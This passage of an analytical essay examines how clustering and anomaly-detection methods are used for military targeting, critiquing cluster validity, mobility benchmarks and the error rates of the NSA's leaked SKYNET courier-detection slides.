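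Deeks gives the fullest legal account of how institutions make the problem worse. She lists the complaints that the US military had faced in the fifteen years or so before she wrote: too little transparency, aggressive readings of the law, decisions based on flawed data, and a dehumanised way of killing. She expects predictive algorithms to reproduce these complaints and even aggravate them. She calls the result a "double black box", in which an algorithm that few people can explain sits inside an organisation that few outsiders can inspect. Opening only one box would not help much. Amina's family would learn little from a published algorithm if the army did not confirm that it carried out the strike, and an honest investigator could make no progress if the program's output had no explanation. Deeks proposes opening the outer box first, through public statements of the law and policy that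 govern these tools.

Lewis and Ilachinski reach a similar conclusion from the technical side. They show that tools to protect civilians are feasible, and say that what remains is "a matter of will". They see no armed forces seeking equipment in order to reduce civilian harm. Even precision-guided weapons, which governments cite as proof of their care, came into service because they hit military targets more effectively.

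King's *Digital Targeting* (2024) offers more indirect support. He finds that armed forces have used AI mainly to process data, not to automate weapons. One of his two cases is the British Army's part in mass COVID testing in Liverpool in 2020. Brigadier Joe Fossey, a veteran of Iraq and Afghanistan, at first thought of the virus much as he had thought of the Taliban, as something he had to locate. His 2,000 soldiers could not put a testing site on every street, and the first sites were in places where the council had already agreed access. To choose better sites, a two-person cell then mapped where residents lived, and later where waste water contained the virus. The health service was at first unwilling to share its data with the Army. King credits the success chiefly to the people involved, above all to the trust between Fossey and a professor of public health, and less to the AI or even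 the data.

In King's second case, a US Army corps helped Ukraine in 2022 by using AI to process data and identify Russian targets, many of which then came under artillery or rocket fire. King is not writing about accountability, and neither case involved picking fighters out of a civilian population by their habits. Both cases still fit the institutional view, because officers used data to answer much the same question in each, and their orders determined whether the answer led to a testing site or a rocket strike.

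Armies can also hold individuals responsible for intelligence failures when they choose to. Sariel resigned from Unit 8200 in September 2024, and in November 2025 the Israeli chief of staff dismissed him from reserve duty over his role in the failures of 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel. The army did not have to settle a philosophical question about machines before holding a commander responsible. But this was a failure to protect Israelis, so the case is weak evidence of what an army will do when the wrong person is on a target list.

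The institutional view is compatible with software making a difference, and Deeks plainly thinks that it makes things worse. But the view assumes that an army could find out what went wrong and say so if it wanted to. If a method made that impossible even for an honest investigator with full access, the institution would no longer be the only cause of the gap.

### Five questions on which the views part

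1. Do the groups that an algorithm finds correspond to anything real? Defenders need at least some clusters to match actual organisations or roles. Chamayou doubts that there is a stable pattern to match, and Amoore and Suchman think that officials partly create the groups they report finding.

2. How often does a behavioural score pick the wrong person? For defenders the fair comparison is with analysts working unaided, so an error rate on its own decides little. Suchman would first ask who had defined an error, and how anyone would discover one among 2,565 people classed as "other".

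3. What do analysts lose when they read behaviour without its context? Sariel agrees that machines cannot understand context and relies on people to supply it. He also wants about one new target a minute.

4. Can anyone give reasons for a target found this way? Deeks worries about predictions that are hard to explain. Aradau and Blanke's work suggests a further difficulty, which is that "her behaviour is unusual" may be perfectly true and still be no reason to attack her.

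5. Does a human's approval make somebody answerable for a mistake, and if so, whom? The defence depends on that approval being a real decision. The institutional view holds that commanders can answer for these attacks if others make them do so, and it would be in trouble if an open, well-run army still could not say how Amina came to be on its list.

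## Do the groups an algorithm finds correspond to anything real?

Nobody labels the people in unsupervised learning, but somebody still has to make four decisions before the first group appears, as two research models of human movement show. Researchers often describe these methods as finding what is already in the data. Xie and colleagues, for instance, present BeSTAD as learning people's behaviour "directly from unlabeled data". If that were a complete description, it would answer a good part of Amoore's and Suchman's complaint, because no official would have decided beforehand what a courier looks like.

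| Decision | BeSTAD | IBAD |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The time of each stop, and 13 kinds of map feature within 500, 1,000 and 2,000 metres of it | One of 18 activities, such as work or shopping, for each time slot of the day |
| What counts as close | Errors in reproducing a trip's timing weigh 1.5, and errors in its surroundings 1.2 | Activities that tend to fill the same days belong together |
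| Number of groups | 6 | 6 |
| Period of data | An earlier stretch of the records, assumed to be normal | April 2016 to April 2017, for the US travel survey |

These settings affect who ends up on a list. When Xie and colleagues dropped the time features and kept only the surroundings, the chance of ranking an anomalous person above a normal one fell only slightly, from 77.5% to 75.7%, but the average precision fell by more than half, from 0.0096 to 0.0042.

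Unsupervised learning does not require a stated definition of the class. An official who writes a rule has to say that a courier is someone who drives more than a certain distance and calls fewer than a certain number of people, and a colleague can object that this also describes a vet. In supervised learning, someone must at least say which people count as examples. K-means needs neither a rule nor examples, and when it finishes, nobody has yet claimed that a group's members are couriers or anything else.

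A person makes the claim afterwards, by looking at the group and naming it. Azarijoo and colleagues describe one daily template, full of midday exercise and recreation, as consistent with retired adults. They say another, which peaks around six in the evening, "probably" belongs to shift workers. Both guesses are sensible, and the first could be checked because the survey also recorded age. An analyst looking at phone numbers in a war zone may have no such data to check a guess against.

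### Four people and two units

A small example shows how much the groups depend on these decisions. An analyst uses k-means with $k = 2$ to sort four people into two groups by how often they call and how far they travel.

| Person | Calls per day | Travel in kilometres | Travel in tens of kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 1.0 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 1.2 |
| C | 3 | 60 | 6.0 |
| D | 11 | 62 | 6.2 |

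For a group of two, the sum of squares that k-means is designed to minimise is half the squared distance between them. A and B differ by 10 calls and 2 km, which gives (100 + 4)/2 = 52. C and D differ by 8 calls and 2 km, which gives (64 + 4)/2 = 34. The total for {A, B} and {C, D} is 86. Pairing A with C and B with D gives a far worse total of 2,501, because each pair differs by one call and 50 km.

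Now the analyst enters travel in tens of kilometres. The 50 km between A and C becomes 5 units, so each of those pairs contributes (1 + 25)/2 = 13.

| Grouping | Sum with travel in kilometres | Sum with travel in tens of kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} and {C, D} | **86** | about 82 |
| {A, C} and {B, D} | 2,501 | **26** |

Changing the unit in one column has completely changed the best grouping. Suppose C is a known courier. With distance in kilometres, C most resembles D, who also travels a long way. With distance in tens of kilometres, C most resembles A, who also makes few calls. Suspicion has moved from D to A, although neither has done anything different.

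Dividing each feature by its spread before running k-means, as a practitioner would, hardly helps with these four people. The rescaled sums are nearly tied, at 4.01 for {A, B} and {C, D} and 4.04 for {A, C} and {B, D}. The result also depends on whose spread the analyst uses. The standard deviation of travel among these four is about 25 km. If the analyst instead used a figure of 26 km from a wider population, and left the scaling of calls unchanged, the second grouping would have the lower sum, 3.75 against 4.01. The records don't show how many kilometres of travel should count as much as one phone call, because that depends on what the analyst wants the groups for.

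The example was designed so that the choice of units changes the groups. If the light callers had stayed near home and the heavy callers had all travelled far, both columns would have given the same two groups, whatever the units. When different features give the same groups, that is some evidence that the groups are more than an effect of the settings.

### What two theorems prove

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, set three modest-looking requirements for any method that groups people from the distances alone, and proved that no method can satisfy all three. Such a method is a function $f$ that takes a table of distances $d$ and returns a division of the people into groups.

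- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number changes nothing, so $f(\beta d) = f(d)$.
- **Richness:** for every possible way of dividing the people, there is some table of distances that produces it.
- **Consistency:** if people in the same group move closer together and people in different groups move further apart, the groups stay as they are.

The trade-off is easiest to see with people in three villages along a road, at kilometres 0, 10 and 18. A program merges the nearest groups first, and the analyst has to set a rule for when it stops. Each of these stopping rules produces three groups, one per village, but fails to meet a different requirement.

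| Stop merging when | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|
| three groups are left | Richness. The program can never report two groups or four. |
| the next gap is more than 5 units | Scale invariance. In tens of kilometres every gap is 1 unit or less, and all three villages merge. |
| the next gap is more than a quarter of the longest distance | Consistency. If the people of the third village flee to kilometre 60, the limit rises from 4.5 km to 15 km and the first two villages merge, although nobody in them has moved. |

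Every method that returns a single set of groups therefore has some awkward property, and whoever chooses the method chooses which one. The theorem concerns how a method behaves across all conceivable tables of distances, most of which will never occur in practice, so it doesn't prove that groups are unreal or that methods will disagree about a particular set of people.

In *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), Shai Ben-David and Margareta Ackerman argue that Kleinberg's impossibility result is largely an artefact of his formalism. They set similar requirements for measures that score how good a grouping is, and those requirements do not contradict each other. The weak point in Kleinberg's formalism is the consistency requirement. Suppose a group's members all move closer together, but form two tight knots. Under consistency, the method must still report them as one group, though most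 people looking at a map would now see two.

A tree can show both the large group and the two smaller groups inside it. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) restates the three requirements for methods that produce trees and adds a fourth, that the order in which people are listed must not matter. It proves that infinitely many methods meet all four. One is a version of the nearest-member merging used for the villages. The corresponding versions of several other standard methods, including average linkage, do not meet all four. This has some bearing on intelligence work, since one of the leaked slides about SKYNET concerns hierarchical clustering.

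The methods that pass can still produce very different trees, but Kuroda and colleagues also proved that any finite collection of them shares a backbone of groups that are far enough from everybody else. This is the most encouraging result in the theory for defenders of behavioural targeting, because a sharply separate group does not depend on which of these methods an agency bought. However, the result takes the table of distances as given. Changing one column of the data from kilometres to tens of kilometres alters the distances by different proportions and so produces a different table. Neither scale invariance nor the backbone protects against that.

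The physicist Satosi Watanabe questioned the distances themselves. His "ugly duckling" theorem, from 1969, holds that if every possible property counts equally, any two different things are exactly as similar as any other two. The four callers illustrate this if each property is treated as a list of the people who have it. Four people allow 16 such lists, counting the empty one. A and B appear together on four of them: {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, C, D}. Every other pair also appears together on four. C is therefore no more similar to one caller than to another unless someone decides that some properties matter more than others.

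*Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) compared this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we cannot tell from the observations alone which word to use for the next emerald. In both cases the data fit many classifications, and choosing one requires something outside the data.

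This result is a strong objection to the idea that similarity is simply there to be found. It is a weak objection to the work of an analyst, who never gives every property equal weight and has already chosen to compare calls and travel. Some choices can still be better than others. A doctor who groups patients by symptoms will see more of them recover than one who groups them by surname. We should therefore ask what would show that the properties used to group phone users were well chosen.

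### Checking a group

Defenders reasonably reply that analysts can test clusters, most commonly for stability. They rerun the program with different starting centres, a random part of the population or another month of data, and count how often the same people end up together. Groups that disappear on the first rerun were probably noise, which is useful to know before anyone names them.

Passing a stability test is less informative than failing one. If any one of the four callers is removed and k-means is rerun on the other three, they stay grouped as before, whether distance is measured in kilometres or tens of kilometres. But the two units produce different groupings, so both groupings are stable even though they contradict each other. This happens because each rerun keeps the same features and units, and so repeats their effect on the grouping.

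Measures of the separation between groups have a similar weakness. When travel is measured in kilometres, the nearest people in different groups are almost five times as far apart as the people within a group. In metres, the ratio rises to about 24 because calls then hardly count. An analyst who trusted this measure could improve the score by effectively ignoring the calls, which are half of the evidence.

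Evidence that played no part in forming the groups is worth much more. Azarijoo and colleagues offer one form of it, replication. They extracted daily templates separately from the US survey and from the GPS traces of 70 people, mostly in Beijing, then matched the two sets as closely as possible. The sets were significantly more alike than chance would produce, and both include a day of work in business hours.

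Some of that agreement comes from how the data were prepared. The Beijing traces carried no activity labels, so the researchers had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, assign them from the survey's list. They told it to treat long, regular daytime stays at non-residential places as work unless other signs pointed elsewhere. The procedure also labels any time slot with no other recorded activity as "home", which helps explain why most templates begin and end there. Even so, people in Beijing and the United States kept similar hours without being told to, so it is fair to conclude that ordinary routines do fall into types. Defenders need a much stronger conclusion, that membership of an armed group is such a type.

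A targeting agency could have outside evidence on that point too. Soldiers capture payrolls and lists of fighters. Detainees and informants describe who carried messages, and a drone crew may watch someone load weapons into a car. Civilian records can also provide evidence against a grouping. A hospital rota, for example, might show that half of the supposed courier group works nights on the same wards. The most convincing use of such material would be a blind test. The agency would withhold half of a captured payroll before running the program, then check whether the withheld names fell mostly into one group.

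Such a test is easy to spoil. If the agency uses the groups to choose whom to watch, it will find more couriers in group four partly because it is not looking in group five. To correct for this, it would have to investigate a random sample from every group, which costs money and intrudes on people whom nobody suspects. If it also counts the men it has killed as fighters unless someone proves otherwise, every strike on group four will appear to confirm that its members are fighters. Even if the test avoided these problems and the groups passed, it would show only that couriers are more common in one group than in the others, and most of that group's members could still be something else.

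### Similar for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its owner. Machine-learning researchers use the name for a model that gives right answers for irrelevant reasons. They had studied the effect mostly in supervised learning, where they usually suspect a bad label or an unbalanced training set. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for it where there are no labels for the task.

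Kauffmann and colleagues began with chest X-rays. They used PubMedCLIP, a model that turns medical images into rows of numbers, so that similar images get similar rows. It learned to do this from images and their captions, without any diagnoses, which Kauffmann and colleagues count as unsupervised. They then trained a small supervised classifier on these rows to separate COVID-19 patients from others. The X-rays came from a large American archive with no COVID cases and a mixed collection posted on GitHub.

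The classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but all of its errors were on the GitHub images, where it wrongly flagged ten of the 25 people without COVID (40%). To see why, the researchers traced which parts of two images made the model treat them as similar. In the COVID pairs they examined, the model had matched writing on the scans rather than features of the lungs. Both patients in each pair did have COVID, so the pairing was correct, but the writing was no evidence of the disease.

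They found related habits in general-purpose image models and measured the damage by changing the irrelevant part.

| Model and task | Change to the images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, kinds of truck | A logo added to every image | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR, kinds of fish | Only images with people in them, classes rebalanced | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins, kinds of fish | The same | 83.1% | 75.6% |

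A supervised model of the same design lost 0.6 points on the trucks and 2.0 on the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the problem comes more from how the unsupervised models learn than from the data. CLIP, for example, learns to match pictures with captions, and lettering in a picture makes that much easier.

Their anomaly test is closer to surveillance. A simple detector scored photographs of products such as bottles and pills by their distance from photographs of faultless ones, and it missed 4% of the defects. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which removed some fine-grained noise, the miss rate rose to 26% because the detector had been relying partly on that noise. A blur filter that removed the noise from the start almost entirely fixed the problem, so an agency that looks for such a fault may well be able to fix it. The ordinary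 practice of holding back some data for a test does not reveal the fault, because the held-back photographs contain the same noise.

These experiments tested similarity and anomaly scores on images, not clusters of people in phone records, so applying their results to targeting is an inference, though a small one. Suppose that most of an agency's known couriers used one network operator, whose towers stand further apart than its rival's and so record longer jumps between places. A program could group the couriers together for that reason alone. The group would pass a stability test, and would even do well on a hidden payroll if the people on it used the same operator, but it would also contain that operator's other customers.

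### Tests on human movement

Research on unusual movement suffers badly from a lack of outside evidence. IARPA's leaflet on HAYSTAC names a shortage of "ground-truthed movement datasets" as the key limitation in learning what normal movement is. The programme works around this with a contest in which teams simulate the movements of a large population, insert particular activities, and try to detect what other teams have inserted. The goals are to detect 80% of anomalous activity and to generate activity so normal that only 10% of it is detectable.

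Other benchmarks work similarly. *NUMOSIM* (2024), by Stanford, Adari and colleagues, simulates Los Angeles and inserts both one-off departures from routine and recurring changes as anomalies. In *Urban Anomalies* (2024), Amiri, Kong and Züfle altered the traits of simulated people, for instance by giving some a bigger appetite. In *CoBAD* (2025), Wen, Cao and Akoglu made unrelated people turn up together. They explain that real movement datasets exist, but none they know of marks which collective behaviour was anomalous.

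The more careful designs keep the inserted changes secret. *Uncertainty-aware Human Mobility Modeling and Anomaly Detection* (2024), by Wen and colleagues, used two private simulations, SimLA and SimJordan, in which independent red teams at the contractor Novateur created the anomalies. Secrecy stops modellers from tuning a detector to anomalies they already know about, but the anomalies are still invented and reflect what a red team imagines suspicious behaviour to be.

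Azarijoo and colleagues came closest to real life by using the Beijing traces, which Microsoft researchers collected between 2007 and 2012. The movements were real, but the team created the anomalies by replacing some days with others from the same person's record, such as a weekend day for a weekday, or with days from somebody else's. They tested nine detection methods on this data and on the simulated Los Angeles data. The figures below give the probability that a method gave a replaced day a higher anomaly score than an untouched one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

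| Method | Los Angeles, own day | Los Angeles, other person's day | Beijing, own day | Beijing, other person's day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| BeSTAD | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| TOD4Traj | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| IBAD | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Isolation forests, a technique from 2008, did about as well on the simulated city as the new model. Nearly every method that worked in the simulation did much worse on real people, which Azarijoo and colleagues attribute partly to gaps in the Beijing records. An intelligence agency's records of a war zone would have gaps too. No method's average precision exceeded 0.16 in any test. BeSTAD, which had scored 0.775 in its developers' own test on simulated Los Angeles, did no better than chance. The comparison is not quite fair to BeSTAD, because it was built to judge a person over a whole period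 and this test scored it on single days. A buyer who read only the developers' paper would not have known how much BeSTAD's performance depended on that difference.

The test also favours IBAD. The researchers accepted a replacement day only if its mixture of templates differed enough from that of the day it replaced, and IBAD detects anomalies by looking for differences in those mixtures. When they gave it templates from the US survey instead of ones learned in Beijing, it scored 0.63 on other people's days and 0.47 on people's own.

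A more basic problem is that these numbers don't measure whether a detector can find a person preparing an attack. Every replaced day in the Beijing test was an ordinary day in somebody's life, so finding them all would show only that the detector can tell a Sunday from a Wednesday, or one resident from another.

Simulation also brings labels back. A simulator records whose behaviour it has altered, so developers can use those records as labels for training. *Hyperspectral Trajectory Image for Multi-Month Trajectory Anomaly Detection* (Rahman, Gudavalli and colleagues, 2026) does this openly with a supervised detector, which matched or beat every other method tested on four benchmarks. Such a detector learns what the simulation's designers consider odd behaviour, so an agency that used one would again be applying a definition of the class, this time written by those designers.

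### Normal life in wartime

All these methods need a period of normal life for comparison, and war can disrupt normal life for nearly everyone at once. One of the recurring anomalies in *NUMOSIM* is a person who starts visiting a new place repeatedly at the same time of day. A family that has fled its home and sleeps every night in a school would fit that pattern. Displacement is also likely to produce the changes in travel that Xie and colleagues score.

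If an agency compares people with the population as it is now, different people stand out. Suppose that much of Amina's city flees, and the average radius of gyration rises from 7 km to 25 km, with a typical spread of 15 km. Amina stays because the hospital needs her. Her own radius is still 4.9 km, but her rescaled value falls from −0.3 to −1.3, so she now stands out because she didn't move. If the agency instead compared each person with their own past, it would clear Amina and flag the neighbours who fled. Neither result has anything to do with fighting. Aradau and Blanke's point that an anomaly need not be an enemy applies here to whole districts.

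Groups change as well as scores. When people flee, the spread of their travel grows, and among the four callers an increase from 25 km to 26 km was enough to group the courier with A instead of D.

Azarijoo and colleagues partly answer this. Because IBAD records what people do and not where they do it, someone who moves house and resumes a similar routine should still look normal. If Amina found night work in a field hospital, her days would keep roughly the same shape. But the model can only describe a day as a mixture of its templates, and the six templates from the US survey are based on Americans going to work, to school or to see friends in 2016 and 2017. A morning spent queuing for water doesn't clearly match any of them. The rule that an empty time slot means "home" would also mislead in a war. If a tower lost power, a system using that rule would record everyone the tower served as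 at home, including people who were on the road.

Retraining the model on recent weeks would help if people's movements had been settled during that time. Another evacuation order would make those weeks out of date, and the model would also have learned whatever the fighters had been doing as part of normal life. Being classed as anomalous harms people even before anyone considers an attack. IARPA's leaflet says that a deep account of normal movement separates anomalous movement from the kind that "maintains an expectation of privacy", and very few people in a city under bombardment would keep that expectation.

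## How often does a behavioural score pick the wrong person?

The most detailed public evidence of how often a behavioural score would pick the wrong person in a real country comes from the NSA. Simulated cities and swapped diary days cannot show this. In June 2012, NSA analysts reported on an attempt to find al-Qaeda's couriers in Pakistan by their phone habits. Couriers carry messages by hand so that a group's leaders can stay off the phone. The news site The Intercept published the analysts' slides, *SKYNET* (2012), in May 2015.

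### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

The analysts had seven selectors they believed belonged to couriers, and wanted to find other phones that "behave similarly". They scanned every selector seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million in all, rather than use contact chaining, which follows calls outward from known numbers. The scan used 80 features of each selector's calls, contacts and travel. The couriers connected to more cell towers than typical Pakistani users, which suggests they travelled more.

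In an early step, the analysts used all 80 features to build a hierarchical clustering tree of seven courier phones and about two dozen ordinary ones. They wrote that the courier groups "mostly stay together". On the slide, four couriers marked "remote comms" are side by side. Two marked "local comms" are close by, with one ordinary user in between, and the seventh is far away among the general population. However, two dozen ordinary users make a very small test. If one in 24 of Pakistan's ordinary phones fell among the couriers, that would be more than two million phones.

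The analysts then averaged the couriers' features to get a centroid, and built a detector that scored other phones by how close they were to it. In the first experiments, the equal error rate was between 10% and 20%. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of couriers missed equals the share of other people flagged. Performance became much worse when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had been seen in Pakistan, had never been seen outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, and did not belong to the United States or its closest intelligence partners. A false alarm rate depends on who the other people are, and the earlier comparison had probably included many who were easy to rule out.

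The analysts then tried a random forest. This method builds many decision trees from random parts of the training data and averages their predictions, as Grothoff and Porup (2016) explain in *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, a critical article for the technology site Ars Technica. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone used more than 40 towers in a month. The NSA trained its forest to distinguish the known couriers' phones from 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones.

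Seven examples are very few, so the analysts looked for more. They searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" together with an office code, collected the phone numbers and removed any that were not mobiles. They kept the numbers with "interesting" travel patterns and added them to the training data.

The table gives the main results. The false alarm rates come from 100,000 test phones, with the threshold set so that the detector misses half of the couriers. The last column uses the full 55 million and shows how many of the 500 highest scorers the NSA had already "tasked", or selected for surveillance, for any reason.

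| Detector | False alarm rate | Mean reciprocal rank | Tasked selectors in top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 (expected) |
| Centroid, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 | not given |
| Centroid, outgoing activity only | 43% | 1/27,000 | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 |
| Random forest, with numbers from reports | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 |

The mean reciprocal rank is higher when a detector puts couriers near the very top. A courier in second place counts as 1/2 and one in fifth place as 1/5, and the analysts average these values. With seven couriers, an average of 1/9.9 means a total of about 0.71, and couriers in second and fifth place would alone supply 0.70 of that. Adding the numbers from reports cut the false alarm rate by a factor of more than 20 but made this measure somewhat worse. The extra examples apparently helped the forest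 rank middling couriers but not those it already ranked highest.

Only the tree was unsupervised, and it did not pick anyone. The software built it without using the labels, and the analysts then checked where the couriers appeared in it. The centroid detector uses labels only for the couriers. The random forest resembles ordinary supervised learning because it compares two classes, but the second class consists of people about whom the NSA knew nothing. This is positive-unlabelled learning, and the analysts provisionally treated every unknown person as innocent.

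### What a test on seven people can measure

The analysts used leave-one-out testing. They trained the detector on six of the seven couriers, scored the seventh, and repeated this until they had scored all seven. This is a sensible way to test with very few examples, because the detector never scores a courier it was trained on.

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who has testified as an expert before war crimes tribunals, told Grothoff and Porup that the NSA's assessment was "completely bullshit" if the agency had tested its model on the records used to train it. The leave-one-out design avoids this problem for the couriers. But the analysts also trained the forest on 100,000 random phones and reported results for 100,000 test phones, and the slides don't establish that these were different phones. If they were the same, the forest had already been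 trained to classify those people as non-couriers, and its false alarm rate among the rest of the 55 million would be higher, perhaps much higher.

The counts behind the percentages are also small. Half of seven couriers is three or four people. If a detector finds four out of seven, a standard 95% interval for the share of all couriers it would find runs from 18% to 90%. Similarly, 0.008% of 100,000 is eight phones. The same kind of interval runs from about 3 to 16 phones per 100,000, or about 1,900 to 8,700 across the 55 million.

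Even these wide intervals assume that the seven were drawn independently from all couriers. According to Grothoff and Porup, they came from a known cluster. If they served the same leaders and used the same roads, data on six of them would predict the seventh much better than a courier in another network. Grothoff and Porup also object that random sampling breaks up ordinary people's social networks but leaves the couriers' network intact. That would matter if the NSA had counted only contacts within the sample. The number of towers a phone visits does not depend on who else is in the sample, so the objection does not apply to the travel features.

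If the forest correctly flagged a courier among the random Pakistanis, the analysts would record a false alarm, because they treated everyone in that group as innocent. A random 100,000 phones would contain about two couriers if there were 1,000 among the 55 million. With only eight false alarms in total, one courier counted this way would make the detector look noticeably worse than it was. In training, the same assumption makes the detector itself worse, because the forest learns to reject people who behave like the hidden couriers.

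### From a rate to a list of people

A false alarm rate of 0.18% across 55 million selectors flags 99,000 phones by mistake, and a rate of 0.008% flags 4,400. Grothoff and Porup give 15,000 for the lower rate because they applied it to Pakistan's whole population, most of whom were not in the scan.

How bad 4,400 mistakes are depends on how many couriers the detector finds alongside them, and so on the base rate. If $C$ of the 55 million selectors belong to couriers, the detector finds half of them and $f$ is its false alarm rate, then

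$$\text{share of flagged phones that are couriers'} = \frac{0.5\,C}{0.5\,C + f\,(55{,}000{,}000 - C)}$$

The slides contain no estimate of $C$, so the table tries three.

| Couriers among the 55 million | Couriers found | Share of flagged phones, at 0.18% | Share of flagged phones, at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 2.5% | 36% |

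With 1,000 couriers and the better detector, about nine in ten flagged phones belong to people who are not couriers. The table somewhat understates the detector's accuracy, because the measured false-alarm rate counts any hidden couriers as false alarms. If the 4,400 flagged phones include the couriers, the couriers' share rises from 10% to 11% in the middle row and from 36% to 57% in the last, still far from certainty.

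The error rates given for SKYNET and Lavender are easy to confuse because they are shares of different groups. SKYNET's 0.008% is the share of non-couriers it wrongly flagged, whereas the rate of about 10% that Israeli sources reportedly gave for Lavender is the share of the people it flagged who were flagged by mistake. If there were 1,000 couriers, about 90% of the people SKYNET flagged would not be couriers.

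A list on which one phone in ten belongs to a courier could be very useful to an investigator, because the rate among phones picked at random would be one in 55,000. Surveillance could rule out the other nine, but an attack on everyone on the list would kill nine other people for every courier. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt* points out that belonging to a suspect network is not enough by itself to make someone targetable, so even the courier might not be a lawful target.

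An agency can improve these odds by scanning fewer people. George Danezis, a computer scientist at University College London whom Grothoff and Porup quote, gives the example of scanning only people within two steps of a known suspect. Suppose an agency scores 20,000 of these people's phones, and 200 belong to couriers. At a false alarm rate of 0.18%, it would flag 100 of the couriers and about 36 other people, so nearly three quarters of those flagged would be couriers.

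That calculation assumes the false alarm rate stays the same, which is doubtful. A courier's cousins and business partners live in the same towns and travel the same roads, so they are harder to tell from couriers than random strangers are. The NSA's centroid detector had done much worse against a more suitable comparison group. If the rate among these 20,000 people were ten times as high, the agency would wrongly flag 356 of them, and only 22% of the flags would be right.

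### When the known couriers are unlike the others

The detector's ranking also depends on how the agency came to know its seven couriers. Let $M$ mean that a person is a member of the class sought and $K$ that the agency knows it. Assuming its labels are correct, only members can be known members, so for a person with features $x$

$$\Pr(K \mid x) = \Pr(M \mid x) \times \Pr(K \mid M, x)$$

The left side is what a classifier can learn from the data, and the first term on the right is what the agency wants to know. The last term is the chance that the agency already knows a member who has those features. If the known cases are a random sample of all members, this chance is the same constant $c$ for everybody, so the earlier formula for positive-unlabelled learning preserves the ranking. Training on a sample of 100,000 unknown people instead of all 55 million changes the scores but, in principle,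 not their order. To turn a score into a probability, the agency must divide by $c$. If it knows seven couriers and there are 1,000 in total, $c$ is 0.7%. If there are 5,000, $c$ is 0.14%. The agency does not know the total, so it can rank people but cannot say how likely any of them is to be a courier.

The ranking itself fails if the agency finds some kinds of member more easily than others. Suppose some couriers carry messages between cities, where checkpoints and informants notice them, while others pass messages on within one district.

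| | Travels between cities | Stays in one district |
|---|---|---|
| Phones | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Couriers | 100 | 200 |
| True chance of being a courier | 1% | 4% |
| Couriers the agency knows | 6 | 1 |
| Known couriers as a share of phones | 0.06% | 0.02% |

Someone in the second column is four times as likely to be a courier as someone in the first. But a classifier trained only on the known cases gives the intercity travellers a score three times as high. If the agency flags all the intercity travellers, it flags 9,900 people who are not couriers and misses two thirds of the couriers.

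Leave-one-out testing would not reveal the problem, because the agency found the test cases in the same way as the training cases, so both have the same bias. Six of the seven known couriers travel between cities, so a detector that flags intercity travellers would find those six and appear to miss only 14%. Ball similarly told Grothoff and Porup that the model would overlook terrorists who differ statistically from those used to train it.

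The slides don't explain how the NSA found its original seven couriers, but it did not choose the additional numbers at random. The analysts kept only numbers with interesting travel patterns, so a courier who stayed put could not enter that part of the training data. A phone number can also appear in a report about couriers because its owner is a courier's brother, or someone an analyst has just cleared. These noisy labels still improved the result on the seven held-out couriers, which counts in the analysts' favour unless the reports also mentioned those seven or their other phones, in which case the training data in effect contained some of the answers.

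### Twenty-one phones and a journalist

In the run on the full 55 million, the NSA had already tasked 21 of the 500 highest-scoring selectors. The analysts wrote that this led them to believe they were "on the right track". Random choice would have produced 0.64 such selectors on average, so the forest did about 33 times better than chance. Six of the top 100 were already tasked, which is 46 times better than chance.

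The 0.64 matches expected by chance in 500 correspond to about 70,000 tasked selectors among the 55 million. They can hardly all have been couriers, so matching some of them indicates that the forest found people who interested the NSA, for whatever reason. Some may have interested it because of how they travelled, in which case the matches arose because the software and the analysts both used travel patterns. Phones used in training would also tend to score highly, and numbers that appear in intelligence reports are likely to be tasked already. The slides do not show whether the analysts removed the training phones before counting. The NSA had no independent check on the other 479.

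In one slide, the highest-scoring selector that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, the Islamabad bureau chief of the broadcaster Al Jazeera, who later sued the US government. Grothoff and Porup describe Zaidan as the highest-rated target overall, but the slide's claim covers only selectors that had travelled to both cities. The slide also labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and lists Al Jazeera as his employer.

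Zaidan often travelled to areas with militant activity to interview insurgents. The NSA used the forest to find phones that moved like couriers' phones, and a reporter doing that work moves in much the same way. His high score may well have measured that similarity correctly, but if he was only doing his job, it was a false alarm in the search for couriers. The NSA's analysts presented him as a finding, so he would not have appeared in their records as an error. Suchman's question about who defines an error therefore matters even to someone who cares only about the statistics.

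### An experiment, a source of leads or a kill list

Grothoff and Porup suggest that SKYNET may have mislabelled thousands of innocent people and possibly led to their deaths. They cite Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, who said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". They refer to a final "kill list" that the project might have supplied, but acknowledge that they do not know what happened to people after the software flagged them.

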